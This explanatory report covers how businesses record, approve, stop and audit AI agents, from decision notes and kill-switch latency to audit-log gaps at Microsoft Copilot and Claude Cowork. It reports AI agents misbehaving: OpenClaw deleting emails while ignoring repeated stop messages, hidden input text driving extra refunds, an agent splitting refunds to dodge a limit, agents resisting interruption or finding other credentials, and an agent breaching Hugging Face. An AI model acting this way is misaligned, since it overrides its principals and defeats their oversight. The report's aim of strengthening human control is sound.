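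If nobody has altered it, stored reasoning shows what the model wrote before the action, and so which explanation was available to anyone watching at the time. It can also expose a factual mistake worth pursuing, such as the agent writing that the photograph showed a cracked coffee machine when it shows a toaster. If the agent wrote that it would split a refund into two payments to avoid the £500 limit, the shop should take that very seriously. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent had no such aim.

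The model's reasoning cannot establish that anyone gave permission. The words "Daniel has approved this" in a transcript show only that the model wrote them, perhaps because they were in the customer's message. The evidence that Daniel approved is the entry in the approval app.

To find out what caused an action, an investigator can rerun the agent on a test system with one thing changed. For example, if the agent makes extra refunds in 18 of 20 runs with hidden text in its input, and in none without it, the text is very probably the cause, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. The test requires the original input and the same model version. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute, because the model composes a new explanation from whatever transcript it receives.

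### A usable decision note

If neither the logs nor the agent's reasoning reliably preserves the reasons for a decision, someone has to record them deliberately. The note can be short. Suppose Daniel approved the £620 refund and also waived the rule about sending the machine back.

| Field | Entry for the refund | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund £620 for a coffee machine that the customer says arrived broken; Maya gave the ticket to the agent | Support agent (AI) |
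| Authority | Refund rules, version of 3 March: supervisors may approve refunds over £500 and waive returns | Support agent (AI) |
| Exception | No return needed, because the courier refuses broken glass; applies to this order only | Daniel (human) |
| Approver | Daniel, 10:13:52, for £620 | Approval app |
| Source | Ticket 8812, the photograph, refund R-2093 | Agent runtime |

The third column records the author of each field, since one label for the whole note would hide that Daniel wrote only one line. Software should fill in this column from the login used to enter the text. If Maya corrects the agent's line, the note should name both of them and keep the original wording.

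The authority field needs a version because rules change. When the shop raises the limit, it should write a new dated note and leave the old one unchanged. Otherwise, a refund that followed the March rules may later look like a violation. Some actions have no individual approval to record. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lets a company choose, for each type of incident, whether the agent acts by itself or waits for review. By default, it acts by itself. The authority for such an action is the plan that allowed it, so the note should identify the plan and whoever set it up.

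The exception field does the most to prevent bad precedents. If each of the six refunds during the courier strike had been marked "Applies to this order only", the support agent would have known not to treat them as a policy.

An approval should also be tied to what the approver saw. At LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, software rereads the current record before applying an approved change to production data, and rejects the change if the record no longer matches the proposal's expected state. The stricter version of this process also requires the approver and the proposer to be different people, though LegalZoom concedes that this is awkward for a small on-call team. In the refund case, rereading the record would catch a payment that Maya had made by hand while Daniel's prompt was waiting.

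Nobody will write such a note for every refund, and most refunds need only the log and a reference to the current rules. The shop could require notes only for exceptions, approvals and changes to the rules. Even then, Daniel has forty prompts to deal with and will be tempted to type "ok". If the agent drafted his reason for him, the note would contain the agent's case for the exception with Daniel's name beside it.

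## Stopping an agent and recording the stop

Daniel can refuse a refund on his phone, but only refunds over £500 reach him. If the agent starts getting smaller ones wrong, somebody has to stop the agent itself. People use "stopping" for at least five different acts, and one of them doesn't halt anything.

### Five acts called stopping

| Act | What it halts | What it leaves running | Who can usually order it |
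|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | New steps by the agent; the runtime keeps the session so that it can resume | Requests already sent, queued jobs and other agents; the credentials still work | The supervisor on duty |
| Cancelling a task | The remaining steps of one task | The agent's other tasks, and work that this task passed on | Maya, who started it, or her supervisor |
| Revoking credentials | Access to every system that relies on them | The agent itself, and its access through any other credential | Whoever manages logins, or the payment system's administrator |
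| Isolating the machine | Network traffic to and from the server that hosts the runtime | Programs on that server, and jobs that other systems have accepted | The security team, or the vendor if it hosts the runtime |
| Reversing effects | Nothing | Everything | The owner of the affected records, here finance |

Pausing is the easiest to undo, so it should need the least authority, but it works only if the runtime carries out the command. Revocation is safer when the runtime may be faulty, because the payment system enforces it. Isolation is useful when nobody knows which credentials the agent holds, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a copied key on another computer.

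Some products combine several of these acts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft, which sells the product, says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

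When a vendor hosts the agent, it may be unclear who has the right to stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the decision belongs to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already ask vendors for a contractual right to stop the agent. That right is much more useful if the head of support can stop the agent with a button than if they have to phone the vendor and wait.

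The vendor or the model supplier may also stop the agent against the shop's wishes. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend a customer's access if the service becomes unlawful or much more expensive to provide. The company accepts no liability for the consequences. The shop therefore needs a way to handle refunds without the agent, even if it never expects to stop the agent itself.

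*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats interruption as a theoretical problem for agents that learn from rewards. If repeated interruptions reduce such an agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the off switch. The paper defines conditions under which interruptions would not distort what the agent learns, and shows that Q-learning, a common learning method, already meets them. A shop's agent probably isn't learning from each stop, so the shop's problem is usually more practical. It needs to know whether the order to stop reaches the payment system, and how soon.

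An agent could get around a stop even if it has not learned to avoid being stopped. If it loses a credential in the middle of a task, it may look for another simply to finish the task. The company should therefore keep the stop control, like the audit log, where the agent cannot change it.

### A stop instruction that did not work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source assistant OpenClaw to her email inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of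 the exchange.

The evidence for this case is decent but comes only from Yue. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the word "reportedly" and relies on a single press report of her account. She had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story, and according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* she called it a "rookie mistake". The case involved a personal inbox, so it doesn't show how often this happens in companies.

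Yue's original instruction failed because it existed only in the model's input. Her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the runtime shortens older parts of a session to make room, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf argues that a prompt cannot enforce the boundary it describes. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, but this case supports his argument. If the runtime had refused to delete anything without a recorded approval, losing the instruction would have done much less harm.

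The later messages failed for a different reason. They were ordinary chat text, so they could work only if the runtime recognised them as commands or the model read them and complied. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model received them and carried on, or whether they waited in a queue.

Within about two days, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but two of her three commands are on the list, so her case probably prompted the change. Her other command, "Stop don't do anything", isn't among the listed examples. The phrase must still be the entire message. A stop button that bypasses the model would be better, because a person watching her inbox disappear shouldn't have to remember the right wording.

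### How many actions happen before a stop takes effect

Even a reliable stop control takes time to use. Someone has to notice the problem and decide to act, and then the order has to reach the systems that carry out the agent's requests. If the agent works at a steady rate, the number of actions it completes is

`N = r × (detection + decision + propagation) + F`

where `r` is the number of actions per minute, the three delays are in minutes, and `F` is the number of actions already in flight, which finish despite the stop.

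Suppose the shop recalls a £40 milk frother and has the agent refund every buyer, at 30 refunds a minute. One in three buyers has already had a refund, but the agent doesn't check for this. Finance notices after 10 minutes, and the head of support takes another 5 to decide to revoke the agent's access. But the agent's token stays valid for another 60 minutes. Ignoring actions in flight, the agent makes 30 × (10 + 5 + 60) = 2,250 refunds, and the duplicates cost £30,000. If revocation took effect immediately, it would make 30 × (10 + 5) = 450 refunds, and the duplicates would cost £6,000.

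The extra hour arises because many applications verify a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the authorization server whether it has been revoked. The head of support may see "access revoked" on her screen while the payment system continues to accept the token. To prevent this, the shop can have the payment system check with the server on every request, or block the agent at a gateway. Zuplo, which sells gateways, reports that it revoked an agent's token mid-run and its gateway rejected the next call. The report is brief and describes Zuplo's own product, but any company could repeat the test on its own system in a few minutes.

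Shorter-lived tokens also help. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew, recommends credentials that expire after a set time. With five-minute tokens, the agent in the example would make at most 600 refunds. The server must also refuse to renew the token, or the runtime will get a new one. The 2,250 figure assumes that the agent had just received a one-hour token. If the revocation came at a random point in the token's life, the token would have an average of 30 minutes left, and the agent would make an average of 1,350 refunds.

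Even with immediate revocation, the agent issues 450 refunds: 300 before anyone detects the problem and 150 while staff decide whether to revoke its credentials. The shop can avoid the last 150 by letting finance pause the agent as soon as anything looks wrong and leaving the harder decision about credentials until afterwards. An automatic limit could reduce the number issued before detection. If the runtime paused the agent after every 100 refunds for someone to check them, the first pause would come after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. But the limit would also interrupt a recall that was going well, so staff would have to raise it for planned work and remember to lower it afterwards.

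Ten minutes is an optimistic detection time for this kind of mistake. Each duplicate looks like an ordinary refund made under a valid login, and finance might not notice until the next day's reconciliation. By then the agent would probably have finished the list, so revoking its access quickly would make no difference.

The number of refunds in progress when the agent is stopped depends on how it sends its requests. If each refund takes four seconds, about two are in progress at any moment. If the agent submits refunds to the payment provider in batches of 500, a whole batch may go through after the stop, because the provider checked the agent's permission when it accepted the batch.

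### Half-finished work

A stop can interrupt a task between any two steps. In the coffee machine example, the payment system paid the £620 at 10:14:06, before the agent had written its note. If someone had cancelled the task at that moment, the customer would have had the money but the ticket would still have looked unresolved. A clerk who opened it the next morning might well have refunded the coffee machine again.

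Anyone who restarts an interrupted task or finishes it by hand should therefore check the payment log first, as they would after a lost reply. The payment system can prevent some duplicates if the runtime gives each refund its own reference and reuses that reference when it retries. But this wouldn't stop the clerk from issuing a duplicate by hand, because that refund would have a new reference.

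Work that the agent has passed on may also continue. A scheduled job can start an hour later under its own login. A sub-agent with a separate credential keeps working after someone revokes its parent's access. Some hosting software automatically restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, which is useful after a crash but would undo a deliberate stop. The shop can find these jobs and sub-agents only if the runtime records each one that a task creates, ideally under the task's correlation identifier.

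Compensating actions can offset some of what the agent has already done, but often not all of it.

| Completed action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refund | Charge the customer again, if the shop is entitled to | The charge may fail, and the customer may have spent the money |
| Changed delivery address | Restore the old address, if a log kept it | A parcel may already have gone to the wrong place |
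| Mistaken email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| Customer data sent to a stranger | Ask the recipient to delete it | The shop cannot verify that they did |

An agent's messages can be harder to put right than its payments, because a message cannot usefully be unsent. Some email systems let the sender recall a message inside the same company, but a customer who received "Your refund is on its way" has a copy and may reasonably argue that the shop should honour the promise.

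One precaution is to delay irreversible actions. If the shop held each email for 20 minutes, none of the recall emails would have left by the time the head of support made a decision, after 15 minutes. Assaraf recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions and letting read-only ones run automatically. He warns that requiring approval for every action in a live system makes agents nearly useless during an incident. A delay is a weaker safeguard than approval, but it doesn't add to Daniel's forty prompts.

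Compensating actions can also do damage. Of the 450 recall refunds, 300 were correct, so reversing all of them would take money from customers who were owed it. Someone has to audit the records first to find the 150 duplicates. The shop should also log each new charge as a separate action linked to the original refund number. If someone deletes the mistaken refund, the shop's records will no longer match the customer's bank statement.

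### Why a precise stop needs separate identities

The payment system can refuse one program's requests and accept another's only if it can tell them apart. Suppose ten programs share a service account and one of them, a refund agent, starts making mistakes. Revoking the account stops all ten, which may include the program that charges customers for new orders, so a minor fault in the refund agent could halt sales.

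The payment system can therefore block only a whole login, which stops every program that shares it. This is true even if the investigator knows which program is at fault, perhaps from the gateway's log, because the payment system receives only the shared login. A gateway that records sessions could block one session and let the rest continue, but only for requests that pass through it.

Shared accounts also slow the decision to stop an agent. A supervisor may pause a single agent on suspicion alone, but if the pause would also halt sales, she will want to be sure and may need to consult other departments. If this adds 20 minutes to the decision in the recall example, the agent makes another 600 refunds.

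A much larger example came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown. It cut off users rather than agents, but for the same reason. Businesses that depend on a model may get little warning of such a restriction because, according to Lawfare, the department can impose an export licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect.

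Some vendors now sell more precise controls. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a product that stops one agent and leaves the others running. This works because each agent has its own permissions, which the customer maps to a responsible owner. A company could get much of the same benefit by giving each agent its own login. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert advises companies to inventory their agents, give each workload an identity and use their cloud provider's existing controls to limit or revoke that workload's access.

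A broad stop is sometimes better than a narrow one. Suppose fifty conversations run under the support agent's login. If one customer's hidden text has misled the agent, it makes sense to stop only that conversation. If someone has put the wrong refund rule in the agent's standing instructions, all fifty are probably affected, and stopping them one by one would waste time. Separate identities let the shop choose between the two stops, but somebody still has to judge how far the fault extends.

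### The stop's own log entry

A stop should leave a record like any other consequential action. Without one, an auditor who finds 450 refunds and no further entries can't tell whether someone stopped the agent, the software crashed or the log is incomplete. The entry for the recall might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Head of support, 14:15:00 |
| Why | Duplicate refunds for the recalled milk frother, which finance noticed at 14:10 |
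| Which agent | support-agent, all sessions; payment access revoked, ticket access unchanged |
| When it took effect | 14:15:01, when the gateway began to refuse requests |
| Last completed action | Refund R-3187, 14:15:03, according to the payment log |
| State left behind | 452 refunds paid, two of them with no ticket note; 450 emails held; no queued refunds |

The last refund came two seconds after the stop because it was already in progress. The transcript might not contain it, so the entry should take the last completed action from the payment log. Recording separate times for the stop order and its effect also lets the shop measure the propagation delay. If the two times were an hour apart, someone would know to check the token settings.

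JetStream promotes its product partly on its ability to show who stopped an agent and why. Auditors would want that information, but the staff cleaning up need the last two fields more, because they have to know which customers received money and which emails are still waiting. The shop should update the entry as staff learn more, without overwriting the original, and add a second entry when somebody restarts the agent.

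Automatic blocks need records too. In testing, Assaraf counts a block as successful only if the action has no outside effect and the block leaves a complete record. If the runtime pauses the agent at a limit, the record should list the rule and the person responsible for that rule as "who" stopped it.

Some ways of stopping an agent can destroy evidence. Switching off a server erases anything that existed only in its memory, perhaps including the input the model was working from. Revoking the agent's credentials leaves that memory intact, so the shop can usually revoke them first, then copy the transcript and the list of queued jobs, and shut the server down last. If the agent is still doing serious damage by another route, the shop may have to switch the server off immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

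### How many companies can stop their agents

Weak evidence suggests that many companies cannot reliably stop an agent. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic containment controls for agents and 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent after deploying it. IDC is a market research firm, but its content marketing director wrote the article, which promotes an IDC product. The article gives no sample size, question wording or dates for the research, and does not define "basic" controls.

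Kiteworks, which sells data security software, reports that 60% of organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 55% cannot isolate AI systems from the wider network. These figures come from Zuplo's article about the official guidance on agents. Zuplo warns that they are from a vendor, and Zuplo itself sells a product that addresses the problem.

IDC's 35% and Kiteworks' 60% don't necessarily conflict, because an organisation may be able to stop an agent eventually but not quickly. The figures come from different research, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that 25% can stop agents only slowly. Neither article says whether these organisations had ever tested a stop. Some respondents who believe they can stop an agent may not know that it has a token that is valid for an hour, and some who doubt they can may only need to disable a login.

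A company can use a drill to measure how quickly it can stop an agent. It could have a harmless test agent write to a dummy record every two seconds, ask the supervisor on duty to stop it, and count the entries that appear after the order. The drill would also show whether the supervisor knows where the stop control is.

### Legal duties to allow a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For an agent, reaching a safe state should also include dealing with the actions it has already taken. If a recruitment agent halts after rejecting half the applicants for a job, the company still has to decide what happens to the rejections.

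The Act's requirement for this ability is part of the high-risk rules, which the EU postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, so JetStream's announcement is premature in claiming that the Act "now requires" it. Those rules also probably don't cover the shop's refund agent. Article 14 sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect and doesn't list what the record of a stop should contain.

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the department could order any of these measures. The company would then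 have to preserve the model and its telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The shop would not have to comply with any of this. The bill covers a company only if it offers the AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and only if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. Bhargava reads it as targeting the developers of the most powerful models and the first companies to build systems on them, not ordinary business users. IDC's advice to build controls "ahead of" the bill's standard is sensible preparation for an incident, but few of IDC's readers would face the fines of up to $20 million a day that it mentions.

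The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The report also notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models, which began in an internal test. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

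Other US proposals are no further along. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the shop's concerns. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would ask NIST for guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Its sponsors had announced it by mid-September but not formally introduced it.

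Paul's example raises the serious objection that stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. IT Brew raises the same concern about critical services that depend on a model. The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this objection. It would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the measures it lists include moving to a backup system or an earlier version. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory shutdown controls would also create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

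Inside a company, the strength of the objection depends on what the agent does. During the recall, the faulty agent pays out £400 a minute in duplicates. If a pause costs the shop £15 a minute in staff time and annoyed customers, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 15 ÷ 400, or about 4%, so finance should pause the agent on a fairly slight suspicion. For an agent that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, a pause could be much more harmful than letting it run with a minor fault. The hospital would need a pharmacist ready to take over the checks before anyone paused the agent.

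## How gaps in the record form and go unnoticed

To pause an agent, someone must first know that it exists and notice that something is wrong. Staff usually rely on records for both, and those records can be incomplete for months before anyone finds out. A record gap is an action, field or link that someone needs to answer a question but can't find in the surviving records. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on the question. Finance can add up the refunds from the shop's payment log, but an auditor can't check Daniel's approval from that log alone.

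| Cause of the gap | Example | What an investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew about the agent | A buyer connects an assistant to the supplier database through her own login | Ordinary entries under her name |
| Recording began late | The agent starts work in March and the shop switches on its log in May | Nothing before May |
| The log did not cover the product | A vendor's log includes its chat assistant but not its desktop agent | Chats, and no sign of the desktop agent |
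| The software omitted a field or an event | The refund entry has no place for an approval | An entry that looks complete |
| A link was lost | The payment system drops the task identifier | Two records that nobody can match with confidence |
| The record expired | The shop deletes transcripts after a week | A link to a deleted file, or nothing |

A backup might still contain a record that was deleted when it expired, but it can't contain information the software never recorded.

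### Why nobody notices

A log looks the same whether an action went unrecorded or never happened. Suppose the support agent opens 400 customers' orders one night for no good reason. If the order system doesn't log look-ups, its log the next morning will be the same as if the agent had opened none.

Alerts do little to reveal gaps because most alerting rules trigger only when an entry matches them. A central log store can warn staff if a system that normally sends 1,000 entries a day sends none. But if a faulty update makes the gateway drop 3% of its entries, the total of 970 looks normal for a slightly slow day.

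Faulty logging also inconveniences nobody at the time. A customer who doesn't receive a refund complains within days, but when the payment system pays the refund without recording who approved it, the customer is happy and the agent moves on to the next ticket.

People read most log entries only when a question comes up, which may take a long time. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds a month, 5% of them have no link to a transcript, and staff investigate two refunds a month. If they picked those two at random, they would find a missing link once every ten months on average, and by then about 500 refunds would lack one. They might notice sooner in practice, because links are missing more often from the unusual refunds that people investigate.

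Routine reviews can miss gaps too. An auditor who checks 50 entries from the payment log will never find a missing one, because she is only checking entries that exist. She needs to start from a separate record, such as the bank statement. If the log lacks 2% of refunds, checking 50 random refunds from the statement against the log gives her a 64% chance of finding at least one missing.

A log can also work exactly as designed and still leave a gap, as the company behind Kubo, a software product, discovered.

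### A log setting at Kubo

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of servers. *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (Kubo, 9 November 2026) describes an AI agent that the Kubo team ran on its own Kubernetes system. Soon after the agent started work, the team saw signs that it had performed some operation there and wanted to check for an unintended configuration change. The audit log showed only which service account had called the system and when.

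One cause was the level of detail in the log. Kubernetes has four settings:

- **None:** the system does not log the event.
- **Metadata:** the entry contains the account, time, resource and type of request, but not the content.
- **Request:** the entry also contains what the program asked for.
- **RequestResponse:** the entry also contains what the system returned.

According to Kubo, many installations log at something close to the metadata level to save storage. At that level, an entry can show that an agent updated a program's settings but not which setting it changed, or to what. Kubo argues that the omission matters less when people type the commands, since their work notes can fill it in, which is true if they keep good notes.

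The other cause was a shared login. The team ran several agent tasks under one service account or a reused token, so every task had the same name in the log. A more detailed log would have shown what changed, but not which task changed it or why.

This is a small case, reported by the company itself in a post that also promotes one of its products. The post does not establish that the agent did any damage. The case is useful mainly because the log was working as configured, yet the team discovered what that setting left out only when it needed the information. Raising the log level would use more storage and increase privacy risks, as any fuller log would.

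### Agents that nobody knew about

A company can't choose suitable log settings for an agent it doesn't know it has. In a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident in their visibility into agents. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

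If both percentages refer to all the respondents, at least half of them were confident and had also found unknown agents. These answers can be compatible, though the press release treats them as a contradiction. A team that searches thoroughly will find agents it didn't know about, and may then have good reason to feel confident. The 18% who found none may have had none, or may not have looked. The headline also claims that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but those agents had already been discovered. The result is decent evidence that agents often start work before anyone responsible for security hears about them, but it can't show how many remain undiscovered.

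Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripts (51%), followed by language-model platforms with custom tools and assistants (47%), business software with built-in automation (40%), and workflows made by developers (40%). An employee can set up most of these without buying anything, so the finance department may not hear about them either.

A company can also lose track of an agent it once knew about. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. If the shop builds an agent for the Christmas rush and its developer leaves in February, the agent may keep its login long after everyone has forgotten about it.

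A company's business logs may well contain an unknown agent's actions, since applications record whatever login it uses. But nobody knows that those entries came from an agent, or where to find its transcript. Microsoft's standard service includes audit logs for its own AI products, but customers have to enable and pay for separate logging of other companies' AI applications. An employee who tries another vendor's assistant could therefore leave no entry in the company's usual AI log.

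### The file names missing from Microsoft's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarise a company's files. When it answers an employee, Microsoft's audit log should record the interaction, and its `AccessedResources` field should list every file, email or other item Copilot used.

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the audit log sometimes failed to show a file Copilot had read. He found this by accident while generating log entries to test a feature Pistachio was developing. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that the omission depended on how Copilot composed its answer. It could happen by chance, or a user could cause it deliberately. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential files without the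 log showing which ones.

Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, and the title of AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* suggests that there was no entry. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) gives a more precise account, in which an audit event existed but did not contain the name of the file. That also fits the "empty log entry" in heise online's *AI assistant*. An investigator searching for a particular file would then have found no sign that Copilot had opened it, even though a count of Copilot interactions would have looked normal.

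Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the status of his report was still "reproducing", the stage before Microsoft starts work on a fix. On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and he could publish his findings on 18 August. He then asked about a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

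Microsoft refused and, by Korman's account, gave two different reasons. It first said that it issues CVEs only when customers must act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's own policy, *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which promised CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even if customers don't have to do anything. Microsoft then told him that it had classified this vulnerability as "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that the second reason is consistent with the policy.

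Korman says Microsoft told him on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. He disagreed, and he has the better argument. A fault in an audit log leaves old entries incomplete even after the fix, whereas most customers can reasonably forget about an ordinary cloud vulnerability once Microsoft has fixed it. Customers needed to know that a search of the old entries could wrongly suggest that nobody had used Copilot to open a file. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in its 2024 post, also encourage assigning an identifier when other parties need to assess a risk.

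Microsoft's side of the story comes almost entirely from Korman. Neither heise online nor Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports a statement from the company beyond its replies to him. Microsoft may have had reasons it didn't share with him.

Korman later added that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the fault a year earlier. According to heise online, Bargury described the logging errors in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If it was the same fault, Microsoft's customers had incomplete log entries for at least a year.

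After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros tested the original problem by asking Copilot to summarise a file, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. This was a single test, but it was independent of both Korman and Microsoft. The writer also found a list of files in a separate compliance record, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox. Companies may not be able to use these compliance records to fill in old audit entries, because Microsoft seemed to have changed what they contain and older ones may not have the list.

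Nobody has published the number of entries affected or shown that anyone exploited the fault. Korman came across the problem by accident, and he argues from this that any organisation with Copilot licences "probably" has an inaccurate log. This is plausible, but he couldn't provide a screenshot of the accidental case because Copilot had truncated his chat history. In its headline, heise online accused Copilot of having "falsified" access logs, which goes further than the evidence. The log left out file names, but no account describes any false ones.

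### Claude Cowork's months outside the audit log

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic told customers in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API did not capture activity in Claude Cowork, its workplace assistant. Companies can use the Compliance API to retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Cowork stored its conversation history on employees' computers. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

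Companies could collect some telemetry, though Anthropic warned that it did not replace audit logging. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes events that record tool calls, files read or modified, and whether a person or the software approved each action. An investigator could use these events to answer many questions if the company had already set up a system to receive them.

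MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (26 March 2026) called the exclusion "an architectural limitation, not a configuration issue". MintMCP sells a gateway that records some of what Cowork did not. Customers couldn't fix the problem with a setting, as MintMCP said, but the limitation lasted only a few more months.

In August 2026 Anthropic extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code, its coding agent, as a beta for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that each session record includes prompts, responses, tool activity, timestamps and the user's verified identity. The beta did not cover Claude Code on the web or through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. It also excluded sessions run on Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

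By late November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* listed Cowork and Claude Code sessions without the beta label it still gave some newer products, so coverage of these sessions seems to have become a standard feature. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says the cheaper Team plan also offers Cowork, but the Compliance API is still available only to Enterprise and Claude Platform customers. For the Claude Platform, the API doesn't provide prompts or responses.

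Customers also have to switch the API on. In a training course for companies introducing Claude, Anthropic advises switching it on before employees get access, because any delay leaves gaps that "can't be filled in later". The same lesson implies that only part of the record is lost. By default, Anthropic keeps ordinary chats until somebody deletes them, so a company may be able to retrieve old ones through the API. But Anthropic captures activity events, and transcripts of sessions on employees' computers, only while the API is on. Those computers may hold the only copies of earlier Cowork sessions, and companies usually wipe an employee's laptop when the employee leaves.

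Anthropic's warning helped anyone who read it at the time, but an investigator who searches a company's records in 2027 may not know that they didn't cover Cowork in March 2026. A vendor's help page normally describes only the current version, so a company should keep a dated list of which products each log covers.

Microsoft also began recording some agent activity late. It told customers that its audit log would start to include administrators' actions such as publishing, deploying, removing and updating Copilot agents. According to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), the log included these actions by February 2026. A search for who deployed an agent before the change may return no entry.

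Vendors' descriptions of their logs can also be out of date. An undated Microsoft training page lists changes to Copilot's administration as missing from the log, but Microsoft's main documentation lists them as included. According to the training page, the log also doesn't support auditing of Copilot in the meeting software Teams if transcripts are off. An administrator who turns off transcripts to protect employees' privacy might not expect to lose audit entries.

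### How much of the record survives

Even a complete record has a limited life. Suppose that some harmful activity lasts `L` days, that `D` days pass between its end and the moment someone stops the deletion of old entries, and that the company keeps its log for `R` days. The number of days of activity still in the log is

`S = R − D`

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of `L`.

Suppose the shop keeps its log for 30 days, and the support agent leaks customers' addresses for 60 days. The shop discovers the leak 10 days after it ends and stops deleting log entries the same day. Of the 30 days still in the log, 10 came after the leak, so the log covers only the last 20 days of the leak, a third of the total. To have a record of the whole leak, the shop would have needed to keep its log for 70 days.

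The table gives the share that would survive for other delays and retention periods, again for a leak of 60 days.

| Days from the end of the leak until deletion stops | Log kept 30 days | Log kept 90 days | Log kept 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 150 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The surviving third is also likely to be the least useful part, because it shows the agent doing what it had already done for weeks. The shop has lost the first 40 days, which would probably have shown what started the leak, such as a change to the agent's instructions or an attacker's first message. An investigator might mistake the oldest surviving entry for the start of the problem.

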